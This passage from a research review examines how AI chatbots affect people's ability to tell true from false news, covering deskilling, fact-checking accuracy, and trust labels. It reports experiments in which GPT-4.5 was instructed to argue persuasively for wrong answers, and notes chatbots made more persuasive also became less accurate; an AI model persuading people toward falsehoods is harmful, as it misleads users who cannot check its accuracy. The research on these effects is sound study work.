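| With the chatbot, compared with just before | +21.3 points |
| Alone before using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (95% confidence interval −15.3 to 1.7) |
| Alone after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points (p < 0.001) |

The last decline came almost entirely from fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. Participants seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, because if they had only become more likely to answer "real", they should have got more real items right.

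This is much weaker evidence of lost skill than it appears from the headline figure. No group did the same tasks for a month without the chatbot, so boredom or harder items in later sessions could have produced the decline. The clearest fall came right after long conversations, when participants may have been tired. They did not do significantly worse at the start of later sessions, and Rani and colleagues suggest that participants partly recovered between sessions. There is no sign in the data that a month of conversations taught people to spot fakes, but the data don't establish that it did lasting damage to their ability to do so.

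The sample was also small. Of the 105 recruits, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, leaving 67. The study used only 49 items, and the analysis adjusted for differences between participants but not between items.

A control group would help, but the conclusion depends on what that group does. Trattner imagines a delayed test on which people who practised with AI and people who practised alone both get 70 percent right, while people who did not practise get 60 percent. The AI users have learned something, but no more than they would have by checking claims themselves.

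He also reports some results from a study of health claims that randomly assigned 552 US adults to see the AI's verdict first, to see evidence and commit to a judgement before the verdict, or to practise with sources alone. About eight days later, 474 returned to judge 16 new claims with evidence but no AI. Committing first had no detectable advantage, and the estimate favoured seeing the verdict first (odds ratio 0.79, confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00).

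The kind of help may still matter. In an exploratory analysis, Rani and colleagues found that conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions were associated with slightly worse detection of fakes at the time (a correlation of −0.18) but better unaided detection afterwards (0.29). They examined many correlations, so this pattern needs a proper test. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study outside misinformation research, offers some support. It found that feedback that helped learners regulate their use of an AI assistant led them to delegate fewer answers to it and improved their performance without it.

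### When the chatbot is wrong or unsure

People's accuracy with an AI assistant can also fall. In an early experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 US adults 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks by humans, some saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to see the ChatGPT fact-checks.

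| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| "False" | 4 | 18 |

Among participants asked about belief, ChatGPT's fact-checks changed the difference score by −4.5 percentage points (confidence interval −10.0 to 0.9), so there was no sign of a benefit and possibly some harm. Human fact-checks raised the score by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT clearly did harm when it called true headlines false, lowering belief in them by 12.8 points. Belief also rose by 9.1 points for false headlines it was unsure about, though there were only two.

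*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52 percent by counting "unsure" as wrong. But a reader who believed every headline except those ChatGPT called false would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly, because the headlines it was unsure about were usually true. Participants had no way of knowing this.

Stronger models give better results. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 US adults rate their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, discuss them with a chatbot and rate them again. The chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searched the web, had one version with left-leaning sources and instructions and another with right-leaning ones, but both also had to consult fact-checking sites where possible. It correctly labelled 80 to 91 percent of true headlines and 85 to 91 percent of false ones, depending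 on the version and the study.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants shifted their beliefs toward the chatbot's verdict, even when its politics differed from their own. A wrong verdict on a true headline hurt their judgment about as much as a right one helped it. The stronger model helped people because it was usually right, not because they got better at noticing its mistakes. He and colleagues did not test anyone later without the chatbot, so their results concern beliefs corrected with its help, not people's ability to judge headlines on their own.

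Current assistants differ in how often they are wrong about news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on questions about emerging news over 14 days. Their average accuracy was 88.1 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on about 1 in 22 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on about 1 in 7.

### Do people keep trusting an assistant that is always wrong?

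In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn from experience which assistants to trust. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

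In the first four conversations, the researchers had the assistant argue for the correct answer every time, half the time (in some experiments) or never. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table gives the share who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Participants learned the correct answers | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
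|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, a question they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, a question they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: students, a question they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: students, a question they had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. In the first experiment, 61 percent of participants switched their answers, but they had been close to guessing, and the researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. The third experiment's result is more striking. Participants had on average been about 95 percent sure of a correct answer, and 48 percent gave it up to follow an assistant that had already been wrong four times.

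True answers had a larger advantage over false ones when people were more confident in their own answer. On the fifth question in the first experiment, the assistant's false answers persuaded people 82 percent of the time and its true answers 76 percent, a difference that was not significant. Jones and colleagues then pooled conversations from all four experiments in which the assistant's record could not distort the comparison. In these, true answers persuaded people 81 percent of the time and false ones 71 percent. Using a model, they estimated that the advantage of true answers was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 percent confident in their own answer and 17 points for people who were 90 percent confident.

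The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and everyone received feedback. Across the five conversations, participants' final answers matched the advisor's 83 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 65 percent with a human. On the last question, participants' final answers matched a human advisor's 65 percent of the time when the advisor's answer was true but only 33 percent when it was false. With GPT-5, the figures were 78 and 63 percent, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

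Noticing a falsehood didn't make people wary of its source, either. In the third experiment, participants without feedback resisted false answers more than true ones during the first four conversations, but in the fifth they followed the unreliable assistant as readily as the reliable one. They may have trusted their own judgment enough to keep their answers, but not enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

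These experiments probably overstate what happens with ordinary chatbots, whose mistakes are mostly accidental and much rarer. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations, none of them about news. But the lack of feedback is realistic, because someone who asks a chatbot about a political rumour may never learn whether its answer was right.

### Trust in right answers and wrong ones

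Average trust in an assistant is a poor outcome for the same reason that average belief in headlines is. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. One user accepts 48 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Another accepts 60 right answers and no wrong ones. Both accept 60 answers in 100, but the first user accepts 60 percent of each kind, while the second accepts 75 percent of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. We can subtract these rates just as we do for headlines:

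trust gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The first user's gap is 0 and the second's is 0.75. A design that made the first user accept 80 percent of everything would raise average trust but leave her gap at 0. She would accept 16 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, which may well be an improvement overall, but she would be no better at spotting the assistant's mistakes.

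Factuality indicators, such as confidence labels and source icons, are meant to widen this gap. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it had one of five kinds of indicator or none.

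Participants barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even though the wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and that of wrong ones at 3.63. Their trust in right and wrong answers differed by only 0.08 standard deviations. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, that difference grew to 1.9 standard deviations, so participants cared a great deal about accuracy.

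Labels expressing high confidence raised the perceived accuracy of answers from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as an answer being correct did. None of the four indicators that expressed confidence detectably widened the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers. They were unlikely to, because the researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers. This was a sensible way to isolate the label's effect, but it means the experiment couldn't measure how well an informative label would work.

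We can make a rough estimate. Suppose a label said "high confidence" on 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, and people reacted to it as they did here. It would widen the gap in perceived accuracy by

0.15 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.12 points

That would nearly double the gap, but only to 0.27 on a scale from 1 to 5. People might pay more attention to a label after learning that it was reliable, but they saw only one screenshot and had no chance to learn this. They also need to know what the label means. In interviews for the same project, some people took confidence to be the chance that the answer was correct, while one thought it meant that the chatbot had already double-checked.

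Average trust before the reveal was highest with plain high- and low-confidence labels and lowest with percentages. A company that chose its design on that basis would pick the labels that made people most trusting, without evidence that they helped people reject wrong answers.

### If help is always at hand

Unaided skill may not matter much if people always have a good assistant. Trattner points out that a calculator is valuable even though it doesn't teach arithmetic. The case is stronger than it may first appear. Suppose a reader judges 70 percent of claims correctly, her assistant judges 95 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 claims, they will disagree about 32:

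assistant right, reader wrong: 100 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5

reader right, assistant wrong: 100 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5

If she knows nothing else about a claim, she should accept the assistant's verdict whenever they disagree. This would hold even if training raised her own accuracy to 80 percent, because the assistant would still be right in 19 of 23 disagreements. On these assumptions, she could be better informed after a month in which her accuracy with the assistant rose and her discernment without it fell.

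But she has to know that the assistant is right 95 percent of the time. If it were right only 60 percent of the time, she would be right in 28 of 46 disagreements and should trust her own judgment. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people can't judge an assistant's accuracy from conversation alone. An assistant's owner can also change its sources or instructions, as He and colleagues did. When Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots more persuasive, the chatbots also became less accurate.

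The woman at the end of her month also has to decide when to ask the chatbot. Alone, she accepts 7 of the 10 true claims and 5 of the 10 false ones. If she asks only about claims she doubts, even a perfect assistant could correct only her mistakes about the 3 true claims she doubted, because she would never ask about the 5 false claims she believed. A chatbot that automatically checked everything she read would solve this problem, but it would make her more dependent on its accuracy.

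People who use an AI assistant must still judge whether it is right, but ordinary lessons in spotting false news may not teach them to do so. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject answered more questions about it correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. The most effective protection was learning promptly when the assistant had been wrong.

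Researchers could test whether such protection carries over to news by giving people an assistant with a realistic error rate and letting them choose when to consult it. They could randomly assign some users to regular spot checks, in which fact-checkers' verdicts appear after the assistant's answers, and others to a briefing on persuasion strategies like the one Guo and colleagues tested. A few weeks later, everyone would judge new claims, some with the assistant and some without it. The researchers would record how often people asked for help and how often they accepted right and wrong answers. If the spot checks widened the trust gap but didn't improve discernment without the assistant, they would still be useful to people who nearly always use one.
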